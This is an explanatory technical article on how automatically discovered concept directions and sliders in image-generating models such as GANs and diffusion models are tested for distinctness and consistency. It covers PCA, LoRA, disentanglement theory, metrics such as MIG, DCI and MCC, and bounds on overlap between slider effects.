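# Testing whether automatically discovered concept directions in image models are distinct and consistent

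## What concept directions are and why they have to be checked

A concept direction is a reusable change to an image-generating model, intended to alter one visual concept in its images, such as the age of a face or the weather over a landscape. The change may act on the random code the model starts from, its internal activations, its numerical representation of the prompt, or its weights. A direction with an adjustable strength is usually called a slider. Since 2020, researchers have developed methods that search a model for such directions automatically, without a list of concepts to look for. The search produces a numbered set of directions, and users still have to check whether they differ from one another and whether each does the same thing every time.

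### How one prompt yields many images

Most of the models researchers now search this way are diffusion models. A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise. Engineers add random noise to a picture and adjust the network until it predicts the noise they added. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the network estimate the noise in it, subtracts part of the estimate, and repeats. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) moved this process out of pixel space to reduce computation. A separate network first compresses images into a smaller grid of numbers (at a downsampling factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64). All the denoising happens on that grid, and a decoder then turns the finished grid into pixels in a single pass. A text encoder converts the prompt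 into a list of vectors, and an operation called cross-attention mixes information from them into the grid at several layers of the denoiser.

The prompt alone does not determine the image. *ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt $c$ as selecting a distribution $p(x \mid c)$ over images, and the noise as selecting one image from that distribution. Its example is the prompt "An image of an elf", which covers both Christmas helpers and majestic immortals. Changing only the starting noise produces a different elf, while repeating the same prompt, noise and settings reproduces the same one.

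Rewording the prompt is a clumsy way to vary a picture of an elf, because even a small change of wording can rearrange the whole picture. *Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) attributes this sensitivity to the combination of prompt and seed. A good concept direction would keep the elf and change only its armour.

### Embeddings, CLIP, PCA and LoRA

An encoder is a network that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar inputs get similar lists. A toy encoder with two outputs might give (0.9, 0.1) for a red car, (0.8, 0.2) for a red lorry and (0.1, 0.9) for a green field. Real encoders output hundreds of numbers, most of which have no obvious meaning on their own.

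The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine between two vectors does not depend on their lengths. The vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) have a cosine of 1, (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of about 0.71, and (1, 0) and (0, 2), which are at a right angle, have a cosine of 0.

CLIP is an image encoder and a text encoder that share an embedding space. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). At each step they took 32,768 pairs and adjusted both encoders to raise the cosine similarity between each image and its own text, and to lower it for the roughly one billion wrong pairings. CLIP therefore tends to place a photograph of a dog in snow near the words "a dog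 in the snow", and near other photographs that people describe in similar words.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the line along which a set of points spreads most, then the line of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. Suppose the points are the heights and weights of adults, both rescaled to the same spread and with a correlation of 0.8. The first component then runs from shorter and lighter to taller and heavier, and accounts for 90 per cent of the variance. The second runs from light for one's height to heavy for one's height, and accounts for the other 10 per cent. Neither component is height or weight alone. PCA always returns axes at right angles, whatever concepts are in the data.

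A LoRA adapter (short for low-rank adaptation) is a small add-on to a trained network. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original weight matrix $W_0$ and train only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product they add to it. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, retraining in full would mean adjusting a million numbers; an adapter of rank 4 has 8,000. On the language model GPT-3 the same trick cut the file to store for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Multiplying the product by a factor $\alpha$ turns the adapter into a slider:

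$$W = W_0 + \alpha BA$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the original model comes back, and larger values strengthen the edit without any new training.

### Directions with and without a name

In supervised discovery, the user names the concept. To build an age slider with *Concept Sliders*, the user describes an old person and a young one, and training adjusts a LoRA adapter until it makes images of people more like one description and less like the other. For concepts that are hard to describe, such as eye size, the user can provide a few before-and-after image pairs instead.

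A direction trained for a named concept can still change other attributes. Gandikota and colleagues found that this sometimes happens when they use a single pair of prompts. When training a direction for age, they repeat the pair with a series of race names to discourage changes to race. Naming the concept does let them test the direction, by measuring how much better the edited images match a text describing the intended edit. For age, the CLIP score rose by 3.93, compared with 1.10 for an earlier editing method called Prompt-to-Prompt. The images also changed less overall, scoring 0.06 against 0.15 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference.

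Unsupervised discovery takes a model, often with a broad prompt such as "monster", and returns a set of unnamed directions. Someone then looks at what each direction does and labels it. Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021) argue in *LatentCLR* that dependence on manual annotation limits supervised methods, while unsupervised methods can find subtle directions that are hard to anticipate. However, an unsupervised direction can't be tested against a name until someone has supplied one by looking at the same images that are being tested.

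### GANSpace and the comparison with random directions

The first searches of this kind worked on generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN produces an image in one pass from a random vector, called its latent code, and is trained against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. In StyleGAN2, a well-known GAN, a small network first converts the latent code into an intermediate code $w$ of 512 numbers, which controls the image.

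In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) drew a million random vectors, computed $w$ for each, and ran PCA on these $w$ vectors. Adding a multiple of one principal component to $w$ edits the image. BigGAN, another GAN, has no intermediate code like $w$, so they ran PCA on the activations of an early layer and used linear regression to map the components back to the latent space. Users could move sliders in a simple interface and name the edits they found.

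Many of the components were usable, but some combined more than one concept. In a model trained on portraits, the first component changed apparent gender fairly cleanly, while the second changed both gender and the rotation of the head. Applying the second component only to the first three layers of the network rotated the head with less change in gender. Limiting the layers did not separate some other mixtures. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and rotating a dog often opened its mouth. Härkönen and colleagues attributed both effects to patterns in the training photographs.

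They then compared the PCA directions with random ones, a sensible baseline because the starting vectors spread equally in all directions and so give no reason to expect any direction to be special. In a model of cats, they held the first eight PCA coordinates fixed and randomised the other 504. The pose stayed roughly the same while the cat's appearance and the background varied. When they did the reverse, the appearance stayed the same and the pose varied. Eight randomly chosen directions did not separate pose from appearance in this way. Randomising only those eight changed almost nothing in the image, while fixing them and randomising the rest changed almost everything.

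They judged all of this by eye, and part of the contrast is expected from variance alone. Eight random directions out of 512 hold on average 8/512 of the variance, about 1.6 per cent, so randomising them could hardly have had much effect, whereas PCA chooses its first components to hold as much variance as possible. The real finding is the division between pose and appearance, which variance alone does not predict. But this finding concerns blocks of eight and 504 components, and does not show whether any single component represents a single concept.

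A test of statistical independence can also miss directions that mix concepts. For the portrait model, Härkönen and colleagues computed the mutual information between pairs of PCA coordinates, which measures how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other. It was at most 0.3 bits, while the entropy of each coordinate was 6.9 to 8.7 bits. The coordinates are therefore very nearly independent, but the second one still mixes gender with head rotation.

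In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, Voynov and Babenko (2020) presented what they called the first unsupervised approach to finding interpretable directions. It trains a set of directions together with a second network, the reconstructor, which receives an image before and after an edit and has to identify the direction that produced the change. Directions with similar effects lead to wrong guesses, so training pushes them apart. *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) uses this method rather than ones with orthogonal directions, on the grounds that interpretable directions do not have to be orthogonal. However, two directions can be easy to tell apart even if each mixes several concepts.

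Later work looked for directions in diffusion models, which lack a compact code like $w$ but offer several places to intervene. *DreamReader* (2026) lists their parts as text encoders, iterative denoising modules, decoders and guidance mechanisms. Some researchers have looked for directions in the activations at the narrowest point of the denoiser. *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) stores its directions as LoRA adapters, while Skierś and colleagues add a vector to the embedding of a single word in the prompt.

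Skierś and colleagues also measured how the discovered directions compare with random ones. For each of five concepts, they generated 2,000 pairs of images, one plain and one with the embedding shifted, and measured the visual difference with DreamSim, a learned measure of perceptual similarity. The discovered directions changed the image about three times as much as random ones of the same length (0.230 against 0.068 for cats, 0.261 against 0.091 for people). This is good evidence that the directions affect the image, but it doesn't show that each one changes only one thing, because a direction that changed five things at once would easily pass the same test.

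### Checking without an answer key

Checking concept directions would be routine if researchers had a list of the true concepts in a model. Skierś and colleagues built a small case with known concepts, using images of squares, triangles and circles whose variation in colour, size and position they controlled. Their method recovered between 94 and 97 per cent of the true space of variation for each shape, although for circles more than a quarter of what it returned lay outside that space. Even here, the scores only measure the directions as a group, because rotating the recovered directions among themselves, so that each one mixed colour with size, would not change the scores.

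Skierś and colleagues note that no ground truth is available for large text-to-image models. Nobody has a list of the concepts in a commercial-scale model or an agreed way to count them. Researchers therefore use proxy measures, which they can compute without knowing the true attributes, and hope that these reflect what they care about.

Some evidence supports this worry. In *RankT2I*, Allada and Yanardag (2026) found apparent duplicates among the directions returned by two earlier methods, SliderSpace and NoiseCLR. SliderSpace's directions 3 and 4 both seemed to add rows to a field of grass, and NoiseCLR's first three directions all seemed to put a green tie on the same man. They were presenting a rival method and judging from a few sample images, so these examples don't show how common duplicates are.

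Five checks recur in this literature. Some of them use the effect vector, which is the embedding of the edited image minus the embedding of the original image. To test orthogonality, researchers compute the cosine between the effect vectors of different directions and look for values near zero. To test consistency, they apply one direction to images from many noise seeds and prompts and compare the effects. To test rediscovery, they rerun the whole search and check whether it finds the same directions. To measure selectivity, they divide the change in the attribute a direction should control by the change in attributes it should leave alone. In studies of human judgement, they ask people whether they see one clear change in the edited images.

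### Two meanings of "random seed"

Consistency and rediscovery involve different random seeds. The noise seed determines the noise from which an image is generated. The discovery seed determines the random choices made during the search for directions: which images or codes the method samples, the initial values for training, and the order of the training data. In GANSpace, the discovery seed determines which million vectors go into the PCA. Methods that store their directions as LoRA adapters have another source of randomness, because Hu and colleagues initialize LoRA's matrix $A$ with random values.

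Papers often write "random seed" without saying whether they mean the noise seed for an image or the discovery seed for the search. *SliderSpace* (Gandikota et al.) requires consistency across random seeds, and the context makes clear that these are noise seeds; the main text mentions no separate seed for the search. The two are also easy to confuse because a search that samples thousands of images uses thousands of noise seeds, and the discovery seed determines which ones.

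Good rediscovery does not guarantee good consistency, or vice versa. A GANSpace edit labelled "wrinkles" ages adult faces but has almost no effect on a child's. With a million samples, PCA would presumably return much the same component on every run, so this direction would be rediscovered reliably despite its inconsistent effect. Conversely, a slider might turn every car red whatever the noise seed, but a second search with a new discovery seed might instead return a direction that makes cars both red and old-fashioned.

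## What it means for directions to be disentangled

A set of directions is disentangled when each direction changes one attribute of the image and leaves the others unchanged. Although no list of the attributes exists, imagining one makes it easier to see what proxy measures can miss.

### The response matrix

Suppose we have listed the attributes of portraits and can measure each one accurately. We apply direction $i$ at a fixed strength to many portraits and record the average change in attribute $j$. The response matrix has this number in row $i$ and column $j$, for every direction and attribute. The unit for each column is the natural range of its attribute. An entry of 1 under age means a change from the youngest adults the model draws to the oldest, and an entry of 0.6 under glasses means the share of faces with glasses rises by 60 percentage points.

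Three well-behaved directions might give this matrix, with columns for age, glasses and smile:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.9 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row has one large entry, each in a different column. The numbering of discovered directions is arbitrary, so we can swap the first two rows, which makes the matrix diagonal. Two duplicate sliders that change only age would also have one large entry per row, but both entries would be in the age column, so no reordering would make their matrix diagonal.

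The result depends on which columns someone chose. A direction that ages a face has one large entry if there is a column for age, but several if the columns are wrinkles, grey hair and hairline instead. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) give the example of an electrical circuit in which one can measure temperature, resistance, current and voltage. The temperature determines the resistance, and the resistance and current together determine the voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A learner with no built-in knowledge of physics might return all four or only two. Joshi and colleagues argue that the right level of description depends on the task and that nobody can work it out from the representation alone.

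### Distinct, orthogonal, selective and independent

Four properties are easy to confuse here. Two directions are distinct if their rows differ, and orthogonal if the cosine between their rows is zero. A direction is selective if its row has one large entry and the rest are small. Statistical independence is a property of the images rather than the directions. For example, age and glasses are independent if knowing a person's age doesn't help predict whether they wear glasses. In practice, people often check only that the two are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

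Take two directions with the rows (1, 0.6) and (−0.6, 1), where the first number is the change in age and the second the change in glasses. The dot product is

$$1 \times (-0.6) + 0.6 \times 1 = 0$$

so the two rows are exactly orthogonal. Yet one direction ages the face and usually adds glasses, while the other adds glasses and makes the face a good deal younger. Neither would be much use as an age slider or a glasses slider. The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which belong to a perfect pair of sliders, also have a cosine of zero.

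Rotating both rows by the same angle does not change the angle between them. Apart from its length, (1, 0.6) is (1, 0) rotated by 31 degrees. A test that uses only the cosine therefore gives the same result for every rotation, including 45 degrees, where each direction changes age and glasses equally.

| Rows (age, glasses) | Distinct? | Cosine | Selectivity of each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | yes | 0 | no side effect |
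| (1, 0.6) and (−0.6, 1) | yes | 0 | 1.7 |
| (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) | yes | 0.20 | 10 |
| (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1) | yes | 0.88 | 1.7 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | no | 1 | no side effect |

Ranking by cosine similarity would put the pair (1, 0.6) and (−0.6, 1) ahead of the pair (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), even though the directions in the second pair are six times as selective.

Orthogonality also depends on the units. If the natural range of age were half as wide, the values in the age column would double, and the orthogonal rows (1, 0.6) and (−0.6, 1) would become (2, 0.6) and (−1.2, 1), with a cosine of −0.55. The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) stay orthogonal in any units. So perfectly disentangled directions are always orthogonal in the response matrix, but orthogonal directions can still be entangled. In an embedding space, even perfectly disentangled directions can fail to be orthogonal, because CLIP does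 not always place separate concepts at right angles.

Attributes don't have to be statistically independent for their directions to be disentangled. Glasses may be more common among older people in a collection of portraits, but a direction can still add glasses to a young face and change nothing else. A search for uncorrelated coordinates may do worse on such a collection, because it can choose uncorrelated mixtures of age and glasses over the two attributes themselves, which are correlated. In *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) call independence a good starting point but add that there was no strong evidence linking it to disentanglement. Their own experiments found a strong relation, though the main ones used synthetic images whose factors they had sampled independently.

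### Why images alone do not determine the axes

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) contains the best-known theoretical result on this subject, a proof that learning a disentangled representation from images alone is impossible without further assumptions.

Their argument assumes that a few hidden factors take random values, independently of one another, and that some process turns those values into an image. The learner can see any number of images but never the values that produced them.

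Let $a$ stand for age and $g$ for glasses (treated as a matter of degree), and let both follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Their joint density is proportional to $e^{-(a^2+g^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance of the point $(a, g)$ from the origin. Turning the axes therefore leaves the density unchanged. After a turn of 45 degrees the coordinates are

$$u = \frac{a+g}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{g-a}{\sqrt{2}}$$

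and $u$ and $v$ are again independent standard Gaussians.

If we call the original process $G(a, g)$, we can define a second process, $G'(u, v)$, that converts $u$ and $v$ back to $a$ and $g$ and then runs $G$. Given random Gaussian inputs, $G$ and $G'$ produce the same images with the same frequencies. But changing $a$ in $G$ alters only age, while changing $u$ in $G'$ alters both age and glasses. The learner receives only images, so it must return the same answer whichever process made them, and that answer must be entangled with respect to at least one of the two. More images do not help, because the two distributions are identical.

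The theorem covers any independent factors with a density, not just Gaussian ones. An ordinary rotation would change the distribution of uniform factors, for example, but converting each factor to a Gaussian, rotating, and converting back preserves it. Locatello and colleagues prove the result only for independent factors, but they expect something similar to hold for dependent ones.

The weak point is the assumption that the learner has no reason to prefer $G$ to $G'$. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real image-making processes may have structure that a suitable inductive bias (a built-in preference for some solutions over others) could exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally converge on the true factors rather than on a mixture. A bias is enough in one classical case. Linear independent component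 analysis can recover the factors if they are independent and non-Gaussian and the process only adds them together in different proportions. For example, two independent uniform factors fill a square, and mixing them by rotation visibly rotates the square.

A little supervision can also be enough. Suppose the learner receives pairs of portraits, along with the information that exactly one factor differs within each pair. Two pictures of the same woman with and without her glasses differ in $g$ alone, but they differ in both $u$ and $v$. The learner can therefore reject $u$ and $v$ without any picture being labeled "glasses".

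Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods had useful biases in practice. They trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress an image into a few numbers, called latents, and rebuild the image from them. The study covered six training objectives, six strengths of regularisation, seven data sets and 50 random seeds. The objective explained only 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Objective and strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed, which is comparable to a discovery seed here.

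They also found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. Quantities such as the reconstruction error showed no clear relation to the scores. When they chose settings by their score on one data set and reused them on another chosen at random, the result matched or beat a randomly selected model in 59.3 per cent of trials. These were small networks trained mostly on toy images, so the percentages are weak evidence about modern diffusion models. Still, the results give little reason to expect that a convenient unlabelled quantity will track disentanglement by itself.

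### What changes when the model is already trained

The theorem does not apply directly to a search for concept directions. The generator already exists, and the researcher can change its input code and see how the image changes. The processes $G$ and $G'$ are no longer interchangeable, because only one of them is the generator being studied. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish between learning a representation from scratch and analysing a network that has already been trained.

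However, the problem of rotation returns if the search criterion can't distinguish a set of directions from a rotated copy. A criterion that depends only on right angles can't do this, as the age and glasses example shows. The random codes often spread equally in all directions, in which case they can't determine the axes either, and something else must.

PCA chooses directions by variance, which separates concepts correctly if they happen to lie along different axes of variation. If age and glasses vary independently and by the same amount in the space where PCA runs, every pair of perpendicular axes in their plane captures the variance equally well, so the pair PCA returns depends on random variation in the sample.

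A search that compares images with CLIP has more information to use, because CLIP learned from texts that people wrote, and those texts mention age and glasses far more often than any 45-degree mixture of the two. This is arguably weak supervision, even if nobody names a concept during the search. It makes success possible but does not guarantee it, and a criterion based on right angles in CLIP's space may still leave out most of the information the texts contributed.

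### Scores for cases where the factors are known

With synthetic data, researchers know the true factors of every image because they chose them. Two scores are common in this setting, and both can detect a rotation.

Chen and colleagues introduced the mutual information gap, or MIG. For each true factor $v_k$, one computes how much information each latent carries about it, takes the difference between the best latent and the runner-up, and divides by the entropy of the factor, which is the most information any latent could carry. MIG is the average over the $K$ factors:

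$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I(z_{\text{best}}; v_k) - I(z_{\text{next}}; v_k)}{H(v_k)}$$

Suppose half the faces are old and half of each age group wear glasses, so that each factor has an entropy of 1 bit. If one latent equals age and the other equals glasses, each factor has one latent carrying 1 bit about it and another carrying none, so MIG is 1. Now suppose the latents are instead the sum and difference of the two factors, with old and glasses coded as 1 and young and no glasses coded as 0. We can tell whether the person is old when the sum is 0 or 2, but half the time the sum is 1, and old and young are then equally likely. The sum therefore carries 0.5 bits about age. The difference also carries 0.5 bits, so the gap is zero and MIG drops to 0.

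DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Here one trains a predictor for each factor, with the latents as its inputs, and records how important each latent was to each prediction. In the version that Joshi and colleagues set out, the importances of latent $i$ become proportions $p_{ij}$ across the $d$ factors, and the latent's disentanglement is

$$D_i = 1 + \frac{\sum_{j} p_{ij}\log p_{ij}}{\log d}$$

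A latent that matters for only one factor scores 1, and one that matters equally for all of them scores 0. With two factors, proportions of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.53. The overall score is an average across latents, weighted by their importance. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor, to measure whether one latent or several are needed to predict it. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions. For the sum and difference above, disentanglement and completeness are both 0, but informativeness is perfect because the two latents together determine age and glasses exactly.

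### How the scores can mislead

A high or low score can be wrong even when the true factors are known. Joshi and colleagues tested this without training any encoder. They drew the factors at random and turned them into latents with a formula they had chosen, so they knew in advance whether the latents mixed the factors. They then computed each score from the factors and latents. A typical run had 1,000 samples and five factors, and results were averaged over five random seeds.

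Their main target was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each factor with one latent so as to make the correlations as high as possible, and then averages them. In their review of 62 papers from related fields, MCC was the most common score, with 25 papers using it. It goes wrong when the factors are correlated. For two factors with a correlation of $\rho$, and two latents that each contain one factor plus a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the other, their derivation gives

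$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1 + \varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon\rho}}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, as in the rows (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1), the correlation between each latent and its main factor is 0.86 when the factors are uncorrelated and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9, even though the mixing is the same. In the reported experiments, entangled latents scored as high as 0.97.

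Small samples also cause false positives. When the latents were pure noise and there were only two samples per latent, MCC was 0.83. DCI's disentanglement score rose with the number of latents per factor, even though every latent was still a linear mixture of the factors. It went from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to about 0.80 with ten, which could matter for searches that return dozens of directions.

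MIG also gave false negatives. Even when the latents matched the factors perfectly, it fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation between factors rose from 0 to 0.99. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) points out that a low MIG can also mean that the latents carry hardly any information about the factors. The gap between the best latent and the runner-up is then close to zero, whether or not the latents mix factors.

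DCI can penalize latents that are not entangled when one factor predicts another. Joshi and colleagues made one factor the cube of another and gave each its own latent, so neither latent mixed the two. A flexible predictor could still work out either factor from either latent, and it assigned importance to both, which brought the disentanglement score below 1. With a linear predictor the drop can disappear, so the score depends partly on the choice of predictor. In portraits, a latent that encodes only wrinkles might score lower because wrinkles help predict age.

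Because they built the latents from formulas, these experiments show that such errors are possible but not how frequent they are with trained encoders. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* does use trained networks. In it, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of VAE on 3DShapes, a set of synthetic scenes with six known factors, using three seeds for each. They computed MIG, DCI's disentanglement and three other scores. SAP measures a gap between the two best latents, as MIG does, but in how well they predict the factor. The β-metric and the FactorVAE metric both use a classifier that has to identify which factor was held fixed in a group of images. Their results for a standard VAE and the two strongest models were:

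| Model | DCI | MIG | SAP | β-metric | FactorVAE metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | 0.669 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.232 | 0.766 |
| β-VAE | 0.805 | 0.169 | 0.224 | 0.230 | 0.871 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.867 | 0.089 | 0.231 | 0.227 | 0.996 |

DIP-VAE-II is nearly perfect on the FactorVAE metric but has only about half the MIG of β-VAE. This conflict between the two metrics deserves more weight than the other results. All six models score between 0.225 and 0.238 on the β-metric, so it hardly separates them. The SAP difference between β-VAE and DIP-VAE-II is far smaller than the variation between seeds, and the DCI figure for DIP-VAE-II is based on two seeds because the third produced an invalid value.

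In Roy and colleagues' interpretation, each latent in DIP-VAE-II predicts a single factor well, but several latents may share a factor, so the matching is not one-to-one. In a response matrix, the rows would be selective, but some would duplicate others. Duplicates lower MIG but need not affect the FactorVAE metric, so the two scores can disagree without either being wrong. In a much larger study, Locatello and colleagues found that five of their six scores were correlated with one another, mildly or strongly depending on the data set. Scores that produce broadly similar rankings of thousands of models can still rank two good models differently.

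### Why a discovered direction has no MIG or DCI score

MIG and DCI require the true value of every factor for a large set of images, and an encoder that gives each image a value for each latent. A search through an image generator usually lacks both. A concept direction is an edit, so a LoRA slider, for example, doesn't assign a value to a given photograph.

Some directions come closer to meeting these conditions. *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) describes a version of MIG for directions in a latent space. It encodes images, projects the codes onto the directions, and computes MIG from the projections. For a GAN, one could do something similar with the known codes of generated images. Both approaches would still need labels for the factors.

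Even with labels and an encoder, MIG and DCI could not establish whether sliders are disentangled, because they measure what one can read from a latent, whereas a slider's user cares about what changes in the image when the slider moves. Mueller and colleagues tested whether high scores on measures of this kind predict good control, using two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated about 380,000 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and used them to train sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into a large number of features. Most features were informative about only one of the four concepts, and the DCI disentanglement score was high.

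Mueller and colleagues then steered the models by changing the top feature for each concept. This often affected several concepts, although the effects of different features hardly interacted. They conclude that showing that two features operate in separate spaces does not establish that either is selective. Diffusion models may behave differently, but in any network, a feature that tracks one concept could still affect others when it is changed.

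## How orthogonality is built into a search, and how much of it survives training

SliderSpace (Gandikota et al.) first chooses a set of perpendicular directions in CLIP's embedding space, then trains one slider to move images along each of them. This is meant to stop the search from returning several sliders that do much the same thing.

### From one prompt to perpendicular targets

The search starts from a single prompt, such as "picture of a monster". Gandikota and colleagues generate about 5,000 images from it, each with a different noise seed. Some fast models produce nearly the same picture from every seed, which leaves little variation to analyse. In that case, the researchers generate the images with a slower model from the same family, or have a language model write more varied versions of the prompt.

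They also use the model's predictions of each image before it is finished. At timestep $t$ the model has a noisy grid $x_t$ and an estimate $\epsilon_t$ of the noise in it. Removing all of the estimated noise at once gives a prediction of the final image:

$$\tilde{x}_{0,t} = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of the grid's variance that comes from the picture rather than the noise. When it is 0.25, the prediction is $2(x_t - 0.87\,\epsilon_t)$. Predictions tend to be blurry at first and come close to the finished image later.

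CLIP turns each predicted image into an embedding $z = \phi(\tilde{x}_{0,t})$. A model that draws in four steps makes four predictions per image, so 5,000 images supply 20,000 embeddings. PCA pools them all, computes their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and finds the vectors that $\Sigma$ only stretches:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - \bar z)(z_k - \bar z)^{\top}, \qquad \Sigma v_i = \lambda_i v_i$$

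Each $v_i$ is a principal component, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the embeddings along it. Because $\Sigma$ is symmetric, $(\lambda_i - \lambda_j)\, v_i \cdot v_j = 0$, so any two components with different variances are perpendicular. When two variances are equal, PCA picks perpendicular vectors.

Pooling the timesteps may add variation unrelated to monsters, because early predictions are blurry and late ones are sharp.

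In their tests on single concepts, Gandikota and colleagues keep the 32 components with the most variance. They keep 64 for art styles and recommend 40 as the default.

### One slider per component

Each slider is a LoRA adapter on the model's cross-attention layers, where the prompt influences the image. During training, the model predicts the final image with and without adapter $i$ attached. The difference between the two embeddings is the slider's effect vector:

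$$\Delta\phi_i = \phi(\tilde{x}^{\,i}_{0,t}) - \phi(\tilde{x}_{0,t})$$

Training then adjusts the adapters to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - \cos(\Delta\phi_i, v_i)\bigr)$$

A slider contributes 0 to the loss if its effect points exactly along its component, 1 if the two are at right angles, and 2 if they are opposite. For example, if the component is (1, 0) and the effect is (0.3, 0.4), the cosine is 0.6 and the loss is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Because the cosine does not depend on length, the loss controls the direction in which a slider moves the image but not how far.

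In the appendix to their preprint, Gandikota and colleagues call this a contrastive objective and refer to its "uniqueness criteria". But each term in the formula contains only one slider and its own component, so training the sliders one at a time would minimise the same sum. In SliderSpace, the only pressure for two sliders to differ therefore comes from the difference between their targets. Voynov and Babenko's method for GANs, by contrast, penalises directions with similar effects during training.

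### Why perpendicular targets do not guarantee perpendicular effects

Gandikota and colleagues write that "semantic orthogonality is guaranteed through the PCA-based initialization of directions". That is true of the targets, but the sliders' effects are orthogonal only to the extent that training brings them close to those targets. An adapter may not reach its target exactly, because the component $v_i$ is a direction in CLIP's space and there may be no small change to the model's weights that moves every image in precisely that direction.

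How much overlap can this leave? Suppose every slider reaches a cosine of $c$ with its own target, so that its effect is at an angle $\theta = \arccos c$ from it. The two targets are 90 degrees apart. If each effect leans towards the other by $\theta$, the angle between the effects shrinks to $90° - 2\theta$, and their cosine is

$$\cos(90° - 2\theta) = \sin 2\theta = 2c\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

The same limit follows from an inequality that Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, derived for speeding up searches through large collections of vectors. For any three vectors,

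$$\cos(x,y) \le \cos(x,z)\cos(z,y) + \sqrt{\bigl(1-\cos^2(x,z)\bigr)\bigl(1-\cos^2(z,y)\bigr)}$$

Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the two effects. With $x = u_1$, $z = v_1$ and $y = v_2$, the inequality limits the cosine between the first effect and the second target to at most $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. Applying it again with $x = u_1$, $z = v_2$ and $y = u_2$ limits the cosine between the two effects to at most $2c\sqrt{1-c^2}$. This second step requires $c$ to be at least 0.707. Below that, each effect can be more than 45 degrees from its target, and the two effects can coincide.

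| Cosine with own target | Angle from target | Highest possible cosine between two effects | Cosine if both miss in the same third direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.707 | 45° | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Suppose one component stands for age and another for glasses. At $c = 0.9$, the age slider's effect could be 0.9 of age plus 0.44 of glasses, and the glasses slider's could be 0.44 of age plus 0.9 of glasses. The cosine between the two effects would be about 0.78, and both sliders would produce older people with glasses, even though each had a loss of only 0.1. To guarantee a cosine below 0.1 between two effects, each slider would need a cosine of almost 0.999 with its target.

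This is a worst case, and it cannot hold for every pair at once, because a slider that deviates entirely towards one neighbour does not deviate towards the others. For 32 sliders at $c = 0.9$, the average cosine over all pairs can be at most about 0.32. If the sliders deviate in unrelated directions, the overlap is close to zero.

The last column of the table may show a more realistic problem. Every adapter pushes the model away from the settings it was trained with, which might give all the sliders the same side effect, such as making images less sharp.

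### The matrix worth reporting

The loss already gives some of the information. An average loss of 0.1 per slider means an average cosine of 0.9 with the targets, so anyone who has trained a SliderSpace has this number. But it gives only an upper limit on the overlap. To find the actual overlap, one has to measure the cosine between the effects of every pair of sliders:

$$M_{ij} = \cos\bigl(\overline{\Delta\phi_i},\ \overline{\Delta\phi_j}\bigr)$$

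The bar stands for an average over images made from noise seeds that neither the PCA nor the training used. The diagonal entries are always 1. Off-diagonal values near 1 or −1 indicate duplicates. A value near −1 means that one slider is the other run backwards.

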